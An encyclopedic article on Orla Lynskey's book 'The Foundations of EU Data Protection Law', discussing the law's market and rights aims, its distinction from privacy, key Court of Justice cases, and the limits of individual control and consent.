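# Orla Lynskey's "The Foundations of EU Data Protection Law" (2015)

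## The book and the two aims of EU data protection law

*The Foundations of EU Data Protection Law*, by Orla Lynskey, is a legal monograph on the European Union's rules for using information about people. Oxford University Press published the 332-page book on 26 November 2015 in the series Oxford Studies in European Law. Lynskey was then teaching law at the London School of Economics. According to a biographical note from the College of Europe, she developed the book from doctoral research at Cambridge.

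By 2015, EU data protection rules had existed for almost twenty years, but it was still unclear what they were for and which harms they should prevent. Lynskey takes up these questions. She argues that data protection began as a regulatory instrument and has grown into a fundamental right, one that gives individuals more control over more kinds of data than the right to privacy does. She wants explicit recognition of this difference, but grants that individual control has practical and conceptual limits.

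Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, such as a name, a phone number, or a vehicle record that can be traced to the car's keeper. Processing is any operation on such data, from collection and storage to analysis and deletion. The data subject is the person to whom the data relate, and the controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process them. Data protection law gives rights to data subjects and imposes duties on controllers. As *New Data Security Requirements and the Proceduralization of Mass Surveillance Law* (2025) explains, the law in principle allows processing if the controller meets a number of requirements, many of them procedural, such as being open about what happens to the data.

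When the book appeared, the main EU data protection statute was Directive 95/46/EC, the 1995 Directive. A directive binds member states to a result and leaves them to write the national law that achieves it. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights took precedence over the Directive. The EU proclaimed the Charter in 2000, and it became binding in December 2009. It protects private life in Article 7 and, separately, personal data in Article 8. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg, the EU's highest court, interprets both the Charter and EU legislation. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU body, applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention does not explicitly protect personal data, as *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) points out, so the Strasbourg judges deal with complaints about personal data under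 its guarantee of private life.

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had proposed a replacement for the Directive, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in January 2012. Negotiators reached a political agreement on it in December 2015, less than three weeks after the book's publication. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and has applied it since May 2018. Lynskey was therefore writing about both the Directive and its planned replacement before the GDPR's text was final.

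### How the law acquired two aims

European states began to pass differing data protection laws in the 1970s. In 1981 the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the Strasbourg court belongs, opened a Data Protection Convention that restricted states from blocking exports of personal data to one another. A state could still interfere with exports because of the special nature of certain data, or to stop people from getting round its law by sending data abroad. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) reports, for example, that in 1989 the French data protection authority stopped the carmaker FIAT from exporting personal data from France to Italy, which then had no general data protection statute.

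By 1990, according to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), the Commission feared that diverging national laws would hinder the internal market, the area in which goods, services, people and capital move freely between member states. It proposed a directive that year, and five years of debate followed. Article 1 of the resulting directive requires member states to protect people's fundamental rights and freedoms, "in particular their right to privacy", when personal data are processed. It also bars them from restricting the flow of personal data to other member states for reasons connected with that protection.

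If every state gives equivalent protection, no state has a good reason to stop data at its border. The European Union (1995) wrote in recital 9 of the Directive (recitals are the numbered reasons that precede the articles) that once national laws had been brought into line, states would "no longer be able to inhibit" the movement of data on grounds of individual rights. On that reasoning, protecting rights is a means to free movement. Privacy rules are harmonised for much the same reason as rules on car headlights, so that a product lawful in one state is lawful in the next. But the EU legislature also wrote in recital 3 that the internal market required the safeguarding of fundamental rights, and in recital 2 that data-processing systems "are designed to serve man".

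Lynskey discusses these two aims in her third chapter, "The Dual Objectives of European Data Protection Regulation". Its headings cover the emergence of the objectives, then a stage when market integration had priority, and finally one when the two stood "on an equal footing".

The market came first largely because of the limits on the EU's powers. The EU can legislate only where the Treaties, the agreements between its member states, allow it to. In 1995 no Treaty article gave it a general power to legislate on fundamental rights, as the Court of Justice confirmed the next year in Opinion 2/94. The legislature did have a power to harmonise national laws to improve the functioning of the internal market, which is now in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). The Directive therefore had to be a market measure, whatever other aims its drafters had.

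A market basis does not guarantee privacy either. In 2006 the EU used the same power to make telecoms companies store records of their customers' communications for the police. Ireland objected that the law's real purpose was to fight crime. The Court of Justice upheld the legal basis in 2009 because differing national storage rules would have burdened the market. The Court struck the law down only in 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*, for violating rights in the Charter.

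### A parish web page

*Lindqvist* showed how awkward it was to base a rights law on a power to regulate the market. It was the first case in which the Court of Justice ruled on the Directive's scope and on personal data on the internet. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003) sets out the facts. Bodil Lindqvist helped to prepare people for Communion in the Swedish parish of Alseda. At the end of 1998 she set up web pages on her home computer so that parishioners preparing for confirmation could easily find what they needed. The pages also described eighteen of her colleagues, with some of their phone numbers and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. Prosecutors charged her with breaking data protection law. She was fined 4,000 kronor and appealed, and the Swedish appeal court referred questions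 to the Court of Justice.

Lindqvist had sold nothing, and her readers were local. Advocate General Tizzano, the Court's independent legal adviser in the case, thought that a law made for the internal market could not apply to her because her activity was not economic. The Court disagreed. It held that a measure based on the power to legislate for the internal market does not need an actual link with free movement in every situation it covers. Otherwise, someone would have to check case by case whether a use of data directly affected movement between states, and the limits of the law would be very uncertain. The exception for household activities did not help her, since anyone on the internet could read the pages.

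This answer is sensible, but it limits how much the market aim can explain. If the Directive applies to a web page for a confirmation class, the market explains why the EU was able to pass the law but explains little about the law's purpose in such a case. Applying the Directive to Lindqvist did not protect trade, and the only interest that makes sense of the case is that of the colleague whose foot injury she mentioned on the page.

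*From market-making tool to fundamental right* (Lynskey, 2013), a chapter published two years before the book, treats this as a general pattern and describes the two objectives as potentially in conflict. Lynskey argues that the Court had loosened the Directive's links to the internal market while giving ever more weight to fundamental rights, and that the unclear relationship between the aims could raise doubts about the Directive's validity. One likely reason is that the Court had annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising in 2000 because large parts of it did not really improve the functioning of the market. The further the Court moved data protection from the market, the more the Directive might also seem to lack a proper legal basis.

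### From market power to constitutional right

The Lisbon Treaty, in force from December 2009, largely removed that doubt for future laws. Under Article 16 TFEU, everyone has the right to the protection of personal data, and the EU has the power to legislate on processing by EU institutions and by member states when they act within the scope of EU law. The legislature therefore no longer has to present a data protection law as a market measure. The treaty also made the Charter binding. Granger and Irion (2018), in *The right to the protection of personal data*, trace the change from a market-building device to a core fundamental right. They note that the official explanations of the Charter name the 1995 Directive, a market law, as one of the bases for the right in Article 8. Judges later interpreted the Directive in light of that right.

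Granger and Irion see the effect in the Court's language. In *Google Spain* (2014), on the removal of search results, the Court read the Directive as requiring "effective and complete protection" of people's rights. In *Schrems* (2015), on transfers of data to the United States, it insisted on a high level of protection. In 2013 Lynskey wrote that the market aim had been playing "second fiddle", a stronger claim than the "equal footing" of the book's heading. The milder claim seems better, because Article 16 still mentions rules on the free movement of data, and in *ASNEF* (2011) the free-movement aim prevailed. Spain had let companies rely on their legitimate interests to process data without consent only if the data already appeared in public sources. This protected people more than the Directive did, and the Court ruled it out because a state could not add its own conditions to the common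 rules.

A section near the end of the chapter is headed "Placing Data Protection on a Regulatory Spectrum". The heading suggests a range from market-making rules to rights-protecting rules, with room for a body of law to sit between them. This would fit Lynskey's wider interests. LSTS's *Orla Lynskey*, a profile from a research group in Brussels, describes her doctorate and the book as concerned with the "dual dignitary and economic nature of personal data", meaning that data is a matter of human dignity and also has commercial value.

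The law's design also makes the idea plausible. Ordinary regulation, such as food safety law, permits an activity on certain conditions and has inspectors check compliance. A classic fundamental right lets a person bring a claim against an interference. Data protection law combines the two. Even Article 8 of the Charter, the constitutional provision, requires supervision by an independent authority, which Granger and Irion count among its atypical features. If the idea is right, the account of an instrument that turned into a right needs some qualification, because the Charter kept the regulatory machinery alongside the right.

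### Why the aims matter in court

The law's aims matter in practice because judges often interpret an unclear word by asking what the statute is for, and they do not all share the same idea of data protection. Ferretti (2016), in a review also titled *The foundations of EU data protection law*, observes that views of the subject often reflect national values and legal traditions.

*R v Brown*, an English criminal case of 1996 reported by Tan (1996) in *Display of computer data on screen not 'use'*, depended on the meaning of the verb "use". The Data Protection Act 1984 made it an offence to "use" personal data for a purpose other than the registered one. A police constable with access to the police national computer for policing twice looked up the registered keepers of vehicles that might belong to people in debt to the clients of a friend's debt collection agency. The first search revealed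 no personal data. The second did, but there was no evidence that anyone had then done anything with the information. The question was whether the constable had used the data by reading them off a screen.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held by three votes to two that retrieving information from a computer did not amount to using it. Lord Goff gave "use" its ordinary meaning and reasoned that retrieving information only puts it into another form, while using it is a further step. Lord Hoffmann relied on the scheme of the Act, which treated processing and using separately and classed retrieval as processing. The prosecution had argued that information counted as data only while it was in the computer, so operating the machine was the only way to use it. Lord Goff pointed out that, on this argument, an officer who idly called up a record would be a criminal,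 but one who heard the same facts from a colleague and exploited them for business would not.

Lord Griffiths, dissenting, also rejected the prosecution's theory. But he gave "use" a broad meaning because he thought that the illegitimate display of someone's data already invaded their privacy, so the harm was complete once the constable had looked. Lord Jauncey agreed with him.

*Brown* is a limited illustration because it concerned a British statute older than the Directive, and the majority relied on the Act's words and structure, not on the free flow of data. The judges disagreed about whether a purpose should govern the text, rather than about whether the market or rights should prevail. Still, it is hard to see what objection to a policeman reading a screen could rest on a pure market rationale, while the objection is obvious if the Act's purpose is to protect privacy. Within weeks of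 the decision, Lord Lester, a member of the House of Lords, asked the government whether *Brown* meant that the Act would have to change to comply with the Directive, given the Directive's stated purpose of protecting privacy (Hansard, *HL Deb 27 February 1996 vol 569 c94WA*, 1996). The Directive's definition of processing lists retrieval and consultation alongside use, and the 1998 Act that replaced the 1984 one has a similar definition.

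The GDPR has not settled which of the two aims comes first. The first paragraph of Article 1 introduces rules on both the protection of people and the free movement of personal data. The second protects fundamental rights, in particular the right to the protection of personal data, whereas the Directive named the right to privacy. *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation* describes this change as a move away from explicit references to privacy. The third paragraph, like the Directive, forbids restricting or prohibiting the free movement of personal data within the EU for reasons connected with data protection. The legislature kept that rule even though Article 16 TFEU meant it no longer needed a market purpose to pass the law.

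## Lynskey's case that data protection differs from privacy

The GDPR's legislature named the protection of personal data where the Directive had named privacy, following the Charter, which has an article for each. Article 7 gives everyone the right to respect for their private and family life, home and communications. Article 8 gives everyone the right to the protection of personal data concerning them, and is unusually detailed for a bill of rights. It requires controllers to process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or on some other legitimate basis laid down by law. People may see the data collected about them and have errors corrected, and an independent authority must supervise compliance.

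Having two separate articles does not necessarily mean that there are two different rights. Some, including the Strasbourg court, treat data protection as the part of privacy that concerns information. Others hold that the two rights differ in both content and purpose. González Fuster and Hijmans (2019), in *The EU rights to privacy and personal data protection*, set out the arguments for each position without choosing between them. They note, in favour of separation, that some early national data protection laws had no connection with privacy, and that the free flow of data has none either.

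Lynskey argues that the rights to data protection and privacy overlap but are distinct. Data protection serves privacy among other ends, but it also covers some data that privacy does not, and it grants entitlements that privacy does not. The publisher says the book challenges the assumption that data protection is "merely a subset" of privacy. The comparison examined here comes from Lynskey's article *Deconstructing Data Protection* (2014), published the year before the book.

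### The cases that merge the two rights

In *Deconstructing Data Protection*, Lynskey argues that the Court of Justice had consistently conflated the rights to data protection and privacy, and should explicitly recognise the difference. Three judgments illustrate her argument.

*Österreichischer Rundfunk* (2003) concerned an Austrian law that required public bodies to report their higher salaries to the state auditor, who published them with the employees' names. The Directive had its own tests for such processing, such as whether the data were relevant and not excessive, but the Court began with the right to private life under the European Convention. It held that an employer does not interfere with private life merely by recording what it pays its staff, but does so by passing names and figures to a third party. If that interference was unjustified, the Austrian law would also fail the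 Directive's tests. The Court thus used privacy to answer a data protection question. In its defence, the Charter was not yet binding, and the Directive itself named privacy as the right to protect.

In *Promusicae* (2008), Spanish music producers wanted the telecoms company Telefónica to identify customers who were sharing songs online. The Court referred to a right that guarantees "protection of personal data and hence of private life". By using the word "hence", the Court assumed that protecting personal data also protects private life.

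The Charter was binding by the time the Court decided *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010). EU rules required the names of all farm subsidy recipients to be published online with the amounts they received, and two German recipients objected. The Court annulled the rules as far as they concerned natural persons. According to Lynskey's *Delivering Data Protection* (2020), this was the first time the Court struck down specific legislative provisions for breaching the Charter. But the Court still combined Articles 7 and 8, and spoke of one right to have private life respected when others process personal data.

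Treating data protection and privacy as the same right can undermine either one. If data protection is only privacy, someone whose data are not private has no grounds for complaint. Milaj (2020), in *Safeguarding Privacy by Regulating the Processing of Personal Data*, warns against the illusion that whatever the EU does for data protection automatically protects privacy too.

### Bavarian Lager and the five missing names

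The charge of conflation fits *Bavarian Lager* less well. The company imported German beer for British pubs, many of which had contracts to buy only from particular breweries. British law let some of these pubs stock a "guest" beer from another brewer, but only if it was cask-conditioned, as mostly British beers were. Bavarian Lager complained to the European Commission in 1993 that the rule kept out imports. In October 1996 Commission officials held a meeting about it with the British government and a European brewers' association. The company asked to attend, but the Commission refused. Britain then extended the rule to bottled beer, and the Commission dropped the case.

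Bavarian Lager wanted to know who had attended the meeting. The Commission eventually released the minutes with five names blanked out. Two of the five had objected to disclosure, and the Commission had been unable to reach the other three.

Two EU regulations now conflicted. The regulation on access to documents does not require applicants to give reasons, but an institution must refuse access if disclosure would undermine someone's privacy and integrity, in particular in accordance with data protection legislation. The regulation on data protection in the EU institutions required anyone who wanted to receive personal data to show a need for them.

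The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts in Luxembourg, ruled for the company in 2007. It held that the exception protected privacy and applied only if disclosure would actually and specifically harm someone's private life. Attending a meeting on behalf of a trade association or a government is not part of a person's private life, so the Commission had to release the names. The company did not have to explain why it wanted them.

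In June 2010 the Court of Justice reversed the General Court, which had limited the data protection regulation to cases where privacy was infringed. The Court of Justice held that the regulation applied in full whenever a requested document contained personal data. Bavarian Lager had given no reason for needing the names, so the Commission could withhold them.

The General Court made data protection depend on privacy, and the Court of Justice refused to. The Court of Justice applied data protection rules to names that were arguably not private at all, which suggests that the rules are independent of privacy. This is evidence against Lynskey's reading, but not very strong evidence, because the Court based its decision on the wording of the two regulations and offered no theory of the two rights. Less than five months later, in *Volker*, it again failed to distinguish them. The word "conflated"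 fits the Court's language better than it fits all of its results.

### More types of data

Lynskey argues mainly by comparing what the rights to data protection and privacy cover and what each entitles people to.

Whether information falls within private life depends on context. The Strasbourg institutions consider where and how it was recorded, what it reveals, how it was used, and what the person could reasonably expect. In *Friedl* (1994), police had photographed a man at a demonstration in Vienna. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the Strasbourg court, found that the photographs did not interfere with his private life. The event was public, and the police had neither attached names to the pictures nor put them through a data-processing system. In *Herbecq* (1998), the Commission rejected a complaint that Belgium had no law on surveillance cameras.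 The cameras recorded nothing, and those watching the screens saw only what a passer-by could have seen.

Data protection law instead applies its definition of personal data whatever the context. A picture taken in a public street is personal data even if nobody has yet identified the person in it, as long as somebody could. (The Directive excluded police work, so it would not have helped Friedl himself, but his case shows how the tests differ.) If a student athlete's race time appears on a stadium scoreboard, a privacy claim over the time alone would probably fail, though one might succeed if the university later combined years of results with medical notes. Under data protection law, the time is personal data from the moment somebody enters it next to her name.

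This part of the argument has weakened over time. *Friedl* and *Herbecq* date from the 1990s, and the Strasbourg court has since interpreted private life more broadly. González Fuster and Hijmans set out the case that it now covers the processing of any information about an identifiable individual, even at work. Charter rights that correspond to Convention rights have the same meaning and scope, so on this view Article 7 has expanded too.

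The definition of personal data is also less fixed than Lynskey's contrast with privacy requires. *Complete and effective data protection* (Lynskey, 2023) describes two rulings that are hard to reconcile. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not personal data about the applicant. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that an exam candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. Purpose and effect depend on what somebody does with the information, so the definition depends partly on context, as it also does in more recent rulings. Data protection law still differs from privacy in that it does not require the information to be private in any sense, but the difference is more one of degree than Lynskey's contrast suggests.

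### More rights over the data, and a difficulty

The comparison of entitlements is more persuasive. Under the Directive, people could demand access to their data, have them corrected or in some cases erased, and object to certain uses, including direct marketing. They also had a right concerning automated decisions. The Strasbourg court's case law on private life contained no such list of rights. In *Gaskin* (1989), a man who had grown up in public care wanted to see his case file. He won because no independent body could decide on access when contributors to the file withheld their consent. The court expressly left open whether the Convention included any general right of access to personal data.

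Data portability is the clearest example. It was part of the GDPR proposal when Lynskey was writing and is now in Article 20. In certain circumstances, it lets people obtain the data they have given a controller, in a machine-readable format, and take them to a competitor. Someone who wants to move ten years of playlists to another music service is not complaining of an intrusion, and it is hard to see how a court could derive this right from respect for private life. The right must instead be justified by the purposes that control over data serves.

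This comparison is awkward, however, because it sets privacy as judges have developed it from a short treaty article against data protection as a legislature has written it out over many pages. The statute was bound to contain more. If the question is whether *Article 8 of the Charter* differs from Article 7, the fair comparison is between the constitutional rights, and Article 8 does not mention portability, erasure or objection.

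Whether or not repealing the right to data portability would breach the Charter, that right gives little support to Lynskey's distinction between data protection and privacy. If repeal would breach the Charter, the EU legislature amended the constitution in 2016 by passing an ordinary statute, and cannot undo it. If repeal would not breach the Charter, portability was never part of the Charter right and cannot show how that right differs from privacy. The natural reply is that Article 8 has a core, which the legislation elaborates and could elaborate differently.

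The Court seems to assume something like this, but it has not said where the core ends. *Delivering Data Protection* explains that in *Schrems* the Court treated the Directive's rule on data transfers as carrying out an obligation in Article 8, which raised a statutory provision to the level of a fundamental right. Yet Lynskey also notes that, according to the Court, some breaches of the GDPR do not interfere with a fundamental right.

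Britain lost the Charter's constitutional protection when it left the EU, and its government then proposed a Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, since abandoned. Gentile writes in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection* that the bill would have reduced data protection to a set of procedural rules. The EU legislature could not go that far, because Article 8 of the Charter itself guarantees fair processing for specified purposes, access, correction and independent supervision. If the GDPR were repealed, the right to data protection would shrink, but these guarantees would remain and would still distinguish it from privacy. Lynskey's claim about "more rights" is therefore strong for data protection law as a whole, but applies to a lesser extent to the Charter alone.

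### Rival accounts of the difference

In a 2006 essay, Paul De Hert and Serge Gutwirth distinguished privacy from data protection by the type of rule each imposes. They described privacy as a tool of opacity, which shields the individual by generally keeping the state out, and data protection as a tool of transparency, which accepts that organisations will process data but requires them to do so openly and under supervision. This distinction avoids Lynskey's difficulty because it does not depend on the number of entitlements, and it explains why Article 8 contains conditions and a supervisor. It is less good at explaining *Volker*, where the Court relied on both articles to stop a publication scheme whose purpose was transparency. It also does not easily explain the outright prohibitions in data protection law, such as the general ban on processing data about health or religion, to which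 the legislature then added exceptions.

Under a test Maria Tzanou proposed in 2013, data protection is a full fundamental right only if judges can find a breach of it by applying its own principles, without first asking about privacy, and only if it can forbid processing as well as regulate it. Gentile classes Tzanou's approach among theories that stress the right's separate and instrumental nature. Lynskey shows that the two rights have different contents. Tzanou's test is more demanding because it depends on whether that difference ever decides a case. *Rundfunk* clearly fails the test, and *Bavarian Lager* comes close to passing.

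Albers, in *Conceptualising the Protected Interests in Data Protection Law*, doubts that data protection serves a single distinct interest. She describes it as a bundle of rights on two levels. At the basic level, people are entitled to appropriate regulation of how others handle data. At the second level, further requirements come from whichever fundamental right the content of the data affects. On this view, Article 8 is useful but "not indispensable". Albers agrees with Lynskey that data protection is more than privacy, but in her theory Article 8 need not account for everything beyond privacy. For example, if an employer misuses data about union membership, freedom of association may explain the wrong better than privacy or data protection.

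### What the Court has said since

In *Digital Rights Ireland*, decided in April 2014, two months before Lynskey's article, the Court struck down the law on storing communications records. The Court found that the law interfered with Article 7 because it made companies keep records about people's private lives and let the authorities see them. It also interfered with Article 8, simply because it provided for the processing of personal data. But the Court found that the law left intact the essence of each right, the part that no law may take away. The essence of privacy was intact because the authorities did not learn the content of communications, and the essence of data protection was intact because companies had to follow certain rules on data protection and security.

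This was progress towards separating the rights, but the Court then assessed the law's proportionality for both rights together. Its idea of the essence of data protection is also odd. González Fuster and Hijmans find it unconvincing because it does not match the structure of Article 8, which includes duties for controllers, rights for individuals and independent supervision. The Court has repeatedly called supervision an "essential component" of data protection but has not said that it belongs to the essence of the right.

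The Court of Justice gave the explicit recognition that Lynskey wanted in *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), where it stated that Article 8 concerns a right "distinct from that enshrined in Article 7" and without an equivalent in the Convention. It made the remark in passing, while explaining why it would not answer an English court's question about whether the Charter went further than the Convention. In *Buivids* (2019), about a man who filmed police officers in a station and put the video on YouTube, the Court still described the conflict as one between freedom of expression and privacy, although the case arose under the Data Protection Directive.

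A judgment of March 2025, *Deldits*, shows that the two rights have separate functions. The Hungarian asylum authority had registered an Iranian refugee, a trans man, as female. He asked for the entry to be corrected, and the authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery. His claim rested on the right to correct inaccurate data, which is in both Article 8 and the GDPR. But the Court relied on the rights to private life and to the integrity of the person to explain why the authority could not demand surgery as proof. Data protection alone would have entitled him to an accurate register, but would not have settled whether he could be required to have surgery to get it.

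### Can a right this broad work?

In *The Law of Everything* (2018), Nadezhda Purtova objects that if data protection covers more than privacy, it may cover too much. Her example is Stratumseind, a nightlife street in Eindhoven where a public–private project used sensors and other sources, including weather data, to predict and defuse trouble. Even rainfall figures may be personal data if someone uses them to assess and influence the people in the street. Once all data are personal, Purtova argues, nobody can meaningfully uphold the GDPR's "highly intensive and non-scalable regime of rights and obligations". Lorenzo Dalla Corte replies that such data do not always have to be personal. Figures on a car's performance, for example, become personal when someone uses them to judge the driver.

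In *Fashion ID*, Advocate General Bobek was worried about who has to comply with data protection law. A German clothes retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook when the page loaded, even if they never clicked it and had no Facebook account. Bobek asked, in a passage quoted in *Delivering Data Protection*, "Will effective protection be enhanced if everyone is made responsible for ensuring it?" The Court held in 2019 that the retailer was a joint controller with Facebook, but only for collecting the data and sending them on.

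In 2023 Lynskey took up Bobek's question. She accepts the wide definition of personal data, since even rainfall figures ought to fall under the law once someone uses them to judge people. But it troubles her that the law imposes much the same duties on nearly everyone. Because the law reaches so widely, a student society that runs a Facebook page is a joint controller of data it cannot see. The society cannot answer a visitor's request for access without help from Facebook's owner, Meta, which helps only because it has chosen to take on that task by contract. Regulators have to deal with neighbours' doorbell cameras as well as the advertising industry, and 82 per cent of the regulators who answered an official questionnaire said they lacked the resources for their work.

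The Court has had to interpret the rules loosely to keep them workable. The GDPR generally prohibits controllers from processing data about people's health, religion and politics, but a search engine inevitably links to pages containing such data. Applied literally, this ban would have made Google's search engine unlawful. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court held that the ban applies to a search engine only when the person concerned asks for a link to be removed. Lynskey objects that this turns a prohibition into a right that people must invoke, and may reward companies that design technology so that compliance is impossible.

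Lynskey acknowledges that her evidence shows a tension between the law's completeness and its effectiveness, but does not establish that the law's breadth has made it ineffective. Wide responsibility has also given regulators some leverage, because they can put pressure on a company through the thousands of websites that use its tools.

Gentile replies that such criticisms repeat a general attack on human rights, which people also call too broad, too costly and captured by private power. She argues that particular failures, such as *GC*, do not discredit the whole right. The right's breadth lets it cover new forms of private power, and its imperfect procedures still force companies to answer questions about what they do with data. She compares it to the right to vote, which remains central to democracy even if many people do not use it.

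This is a fair answer to anyone who would abandon the right, but it only partly addresses Lynskey's point. An unused vote does very little harm to other people, whereas a duty that a student society cannot perform leaves the visitor without a remedy and takes up the regulator's time. Gentile grants that enforcement needs more resources and that procedures can favour the stronger party. Lynskey does not want a weaker right, and suggests that reform might begin by separating the demands of informational privacy from those of fair information governance, which the case law still mixes.

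## What individual control is for and where it falls short

Individual control is the power to influence who processes one's data, how and for what purpose. The rights to access, erasure and portability give people some of this power. Ursic (2019) reports in *Uncontrollable*, a Leiden doctoral thesis that cites the book, that Lynskey makes control a "normative anchor" for data protection as a fundamental right. That position needs a further argument, since few people want to manage data for its own sake. Lynskey gave one in her 2014 article, *Deconstructing Data Protection*. She argued that more control helps people develop their personalities freely and reduces the advantages in knowledge and bargaining strength (information and power asymmetries) that organisations have over the people whose data they process.

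### Freedom to show different sides

The link between control and personality comes from German constitutional law. In 1983 West Germany planned a full census, and the statute let local authorities use the answers to correct their registers of residents. On 15 December of that year, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the census but struck down the rules that allowed this. It held that the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality include a right to informational self-determination. Under this right, people in principle decide how their data are disclosed and used.

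The German court was concerned about how people behave when they do not know what others have recorded about them. In the translation that Ursic quotes, their freedom to make plans or decisions "may be significantly inhibited". Someone who expects the state to note who attends a political meeting may stay at home, which harms democracy as well as the individual. But the court also limited people's control over their data. The state may still require answers to a census if a clear statute provides for it, the public interest is strong enough and the demand is proportionate.

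Drafts of the EU Charter from 2000 also mentioned self-determination, but the final Article 8 does not. This history only partly supports Lynskey, because the drafters evidently had the German idea in mind but left the phrase out and did not make consent essential. Ursic adds that the Commission often used the language of control while preparing the GDPR, and that recital 7 includes it, but the Court of Justice had not adopted it.

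Lynskey connects control with personality through "selective presentation", a person's ability to show different sides of themselves to different people. Her example is a student who speaks one way in a bar and another way at home, without deceiving anyone. If a recording from the bar reaches the family, the student can no longer keep the two settings apart and may be more guarded in the bar next time. The harm comes from moving the words to a setting the student did not choose them for. It does not depend on the words being secret, since everyone at the table heard them.

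Selective presentation cannot justify unlimited control, because the audience kept from seeing something sometimes has a good claim to know it. For example, a politician who promises opposite things to two groups of voters is presenting himself selectively. The German court's proportionality test allows for such cases, and any European right to control needs a similar limit.

### What the seller knows

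Lynskey illustrates the asymmetries with a seller who learns the highest price a buyer will accept. Suppose a traveller would pay up to 300 euros for a flight that the airline would sell for 180. If neither side knows the other's limit, they may settle on any price in between, and both gain. If the airline has learned that the traveller must attend a wedding that weekend, it can ask for 295 euros and keep 115 of the 120 euros they could have shared. The traveller loses bargaining power even though the wedding was never a secret.

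Two data protection rules, purpose limitation and opt-in consent, should help. Purpose limitation requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse them in ways incompatible with those purposes. If a traveller saves the date of a wedding in a calendar app to get a reminder, the app could not simply pass the date to an airline for pricing. Under opt-in consent, the airline has to ask before it uses the data, so it can't use them if the traveller does nothing. The traveller at least learns from the request that the data matter.

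These rules are weaker than they look if the airline can reward disclosure, for example by offering a discount to customers who share their plans. People with flexible dates would accept, and the airline could guess that many of those who refuse have to travel. Each customer would still control their own data, but those who refused to share it would pay more.

The aims of free personality and balanced power can also conflict. If someone wants to sell their browsing history for 50 euros, respect for their choices seems to favour allowing the sale, while concern about asymmetries suggests stopping it if only the buyer understands the consequences. Lynskey's opposition to property rights in personal data shows how she would resolve this. In *Future Thinking*, a 2018 Internet Society interview, she called such rights "a terrible idea" and noted that the book discusses the issue. Owners would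 lose all their rights over the data once they signed a contract with a technology company, and data protection could become a luxury for people who did not need the money.

The control Lynskey defends is narrower than ownership, because people cannot sell their data outright, but also stronger, because they cannot sign away their right to see or correct the data. Ursic defends these restrictions as a limited form of paternalism, arguing that people often react badly to the risks of data processing or do not react at all.

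### Why people cannot manage it alone

Lynskey devotes one chapter to the role of individual control and the next to its practical and conceptual limits. Herke Kranenborg, reviewing the book in *International Data Privacy Law*, praised Lynskey for addressing difficult questions that other scholars raise but leave unresolved, and for making a complicated subject accessible. This praise comes from an extract that the bookseller Abbey's uses to promote the book, so it doesn't show whether Kranenborg also had criticisms. The public abstract of Ferretti's 2016 review contains only general remarks on data protection. The public record of the *Common Market Law Review*'s 2018 *Book Review* gives only a title.

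The best-documented practical limit on individual control in the book is the scale and complexity of online processing. According to *Pursuing effective data protection*, the London School of Economics' account of Lynskey's research, the book concludes that individuals alone cannot ensure effective protection. In January 2019, for example, the French data protection authority fined Google 50 million euros, partly because users sometimes needed five or six steps to find out what the company did with their data across about twenty services. In *The Discourse of Control and Consent over Data* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti argues that the authority asked for too little, since Google could comply by redesigning some pages and complete information is a fiction in any case.

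More settings may even make matters worse. Ursic describes research by Laura Brandimarte, Alessandro Acquisti and George Loewenstein, who found that people with finer privacy controls felt safer and revealed more sensitive information to a larger audience. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting people record their choices about online tracking once, in their browser, and requiring websites to respect them. This would save people many clicks but would not help them judge what a company might do with the data.

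That judgement is difficult because the harm often lies in the future. A runner who shares heart-rate readings with a fitness app can weigh the benefit today, but cannot know who will own the app in five years or what an insurer could then infer from the old readings. The right to withdraw consent helps only if the runner learns of the new use in time.

Bietti stresses that control also becomes hard to define when data concern several people. If Anna uploads her phone's address book to a messaging service, she discloses Ben's number as well. If either of them can authorise the upload, Ben has no control, but if both must agree, Ben can stop Anna from using her own address book. Better information cannot remove this conflict, and a theory that gives each person control over their own data does not determine whose decision should prevail.

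Other rights and interests may override people's choices about their data, and Lynskey's chapter on reconciling data protection with them comes before her two on control. A tax authority could not work if taxpayers could refuse to let it process their income data, and a newspaper could not investigate a minister who could veto the story. The GDPR therefore lists several legal bases besides consent, including legal obligations and tasks in the public interest. Ursic considers rights such as access and objection more promising than consent because they can still apply when a controller relies on another basis.

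### Consent to a dominant social network

The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given". According to LSE's account, the book's conclusions cast doubt on whether consent can meet this standard when a service has no competitors and people need it for their social and professional lives.

A student's seminar group, flatmates and football club might all organise themselves on one social network, which will open an account only if the student agrees to let it track their visits to other websites for advertising. A rival network with better terms is of little use because the student's friends are not on it, so the student clicks "accept". Refusing would mean missing seminars and matches, and the network does not need the tracking to deliver messages about either. These facts count against calling the choice free, even though nobody needs a social network to survive and the student receives a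 service in return.

Consent is most doubtful when a dominant company makes its service conditional on unnecessary processing. If the same network let the student refuse tracking and keep the account, the student could consent freely however large the network was. If a small network insisted on tracking while ten similar ones did not, the student could go elsewhere.

In February 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled against Facebook in a case of this kind. Facebook had 95 per cent of daily active users in the German market for social networks. Its terms let it combine data from its own services, such as WhatsApp and Instagram, and from other companies' websites in a single user profile. The authority found that users had not validly consented, because they could not use Facebook without agreeing to the terms, and that Facebook had abused its dominant position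 by imposing them. Bietti finds the reasoning incomplete because it does not clearly explain whether the wrong lay in forcing people to agree or in the terms themselves.

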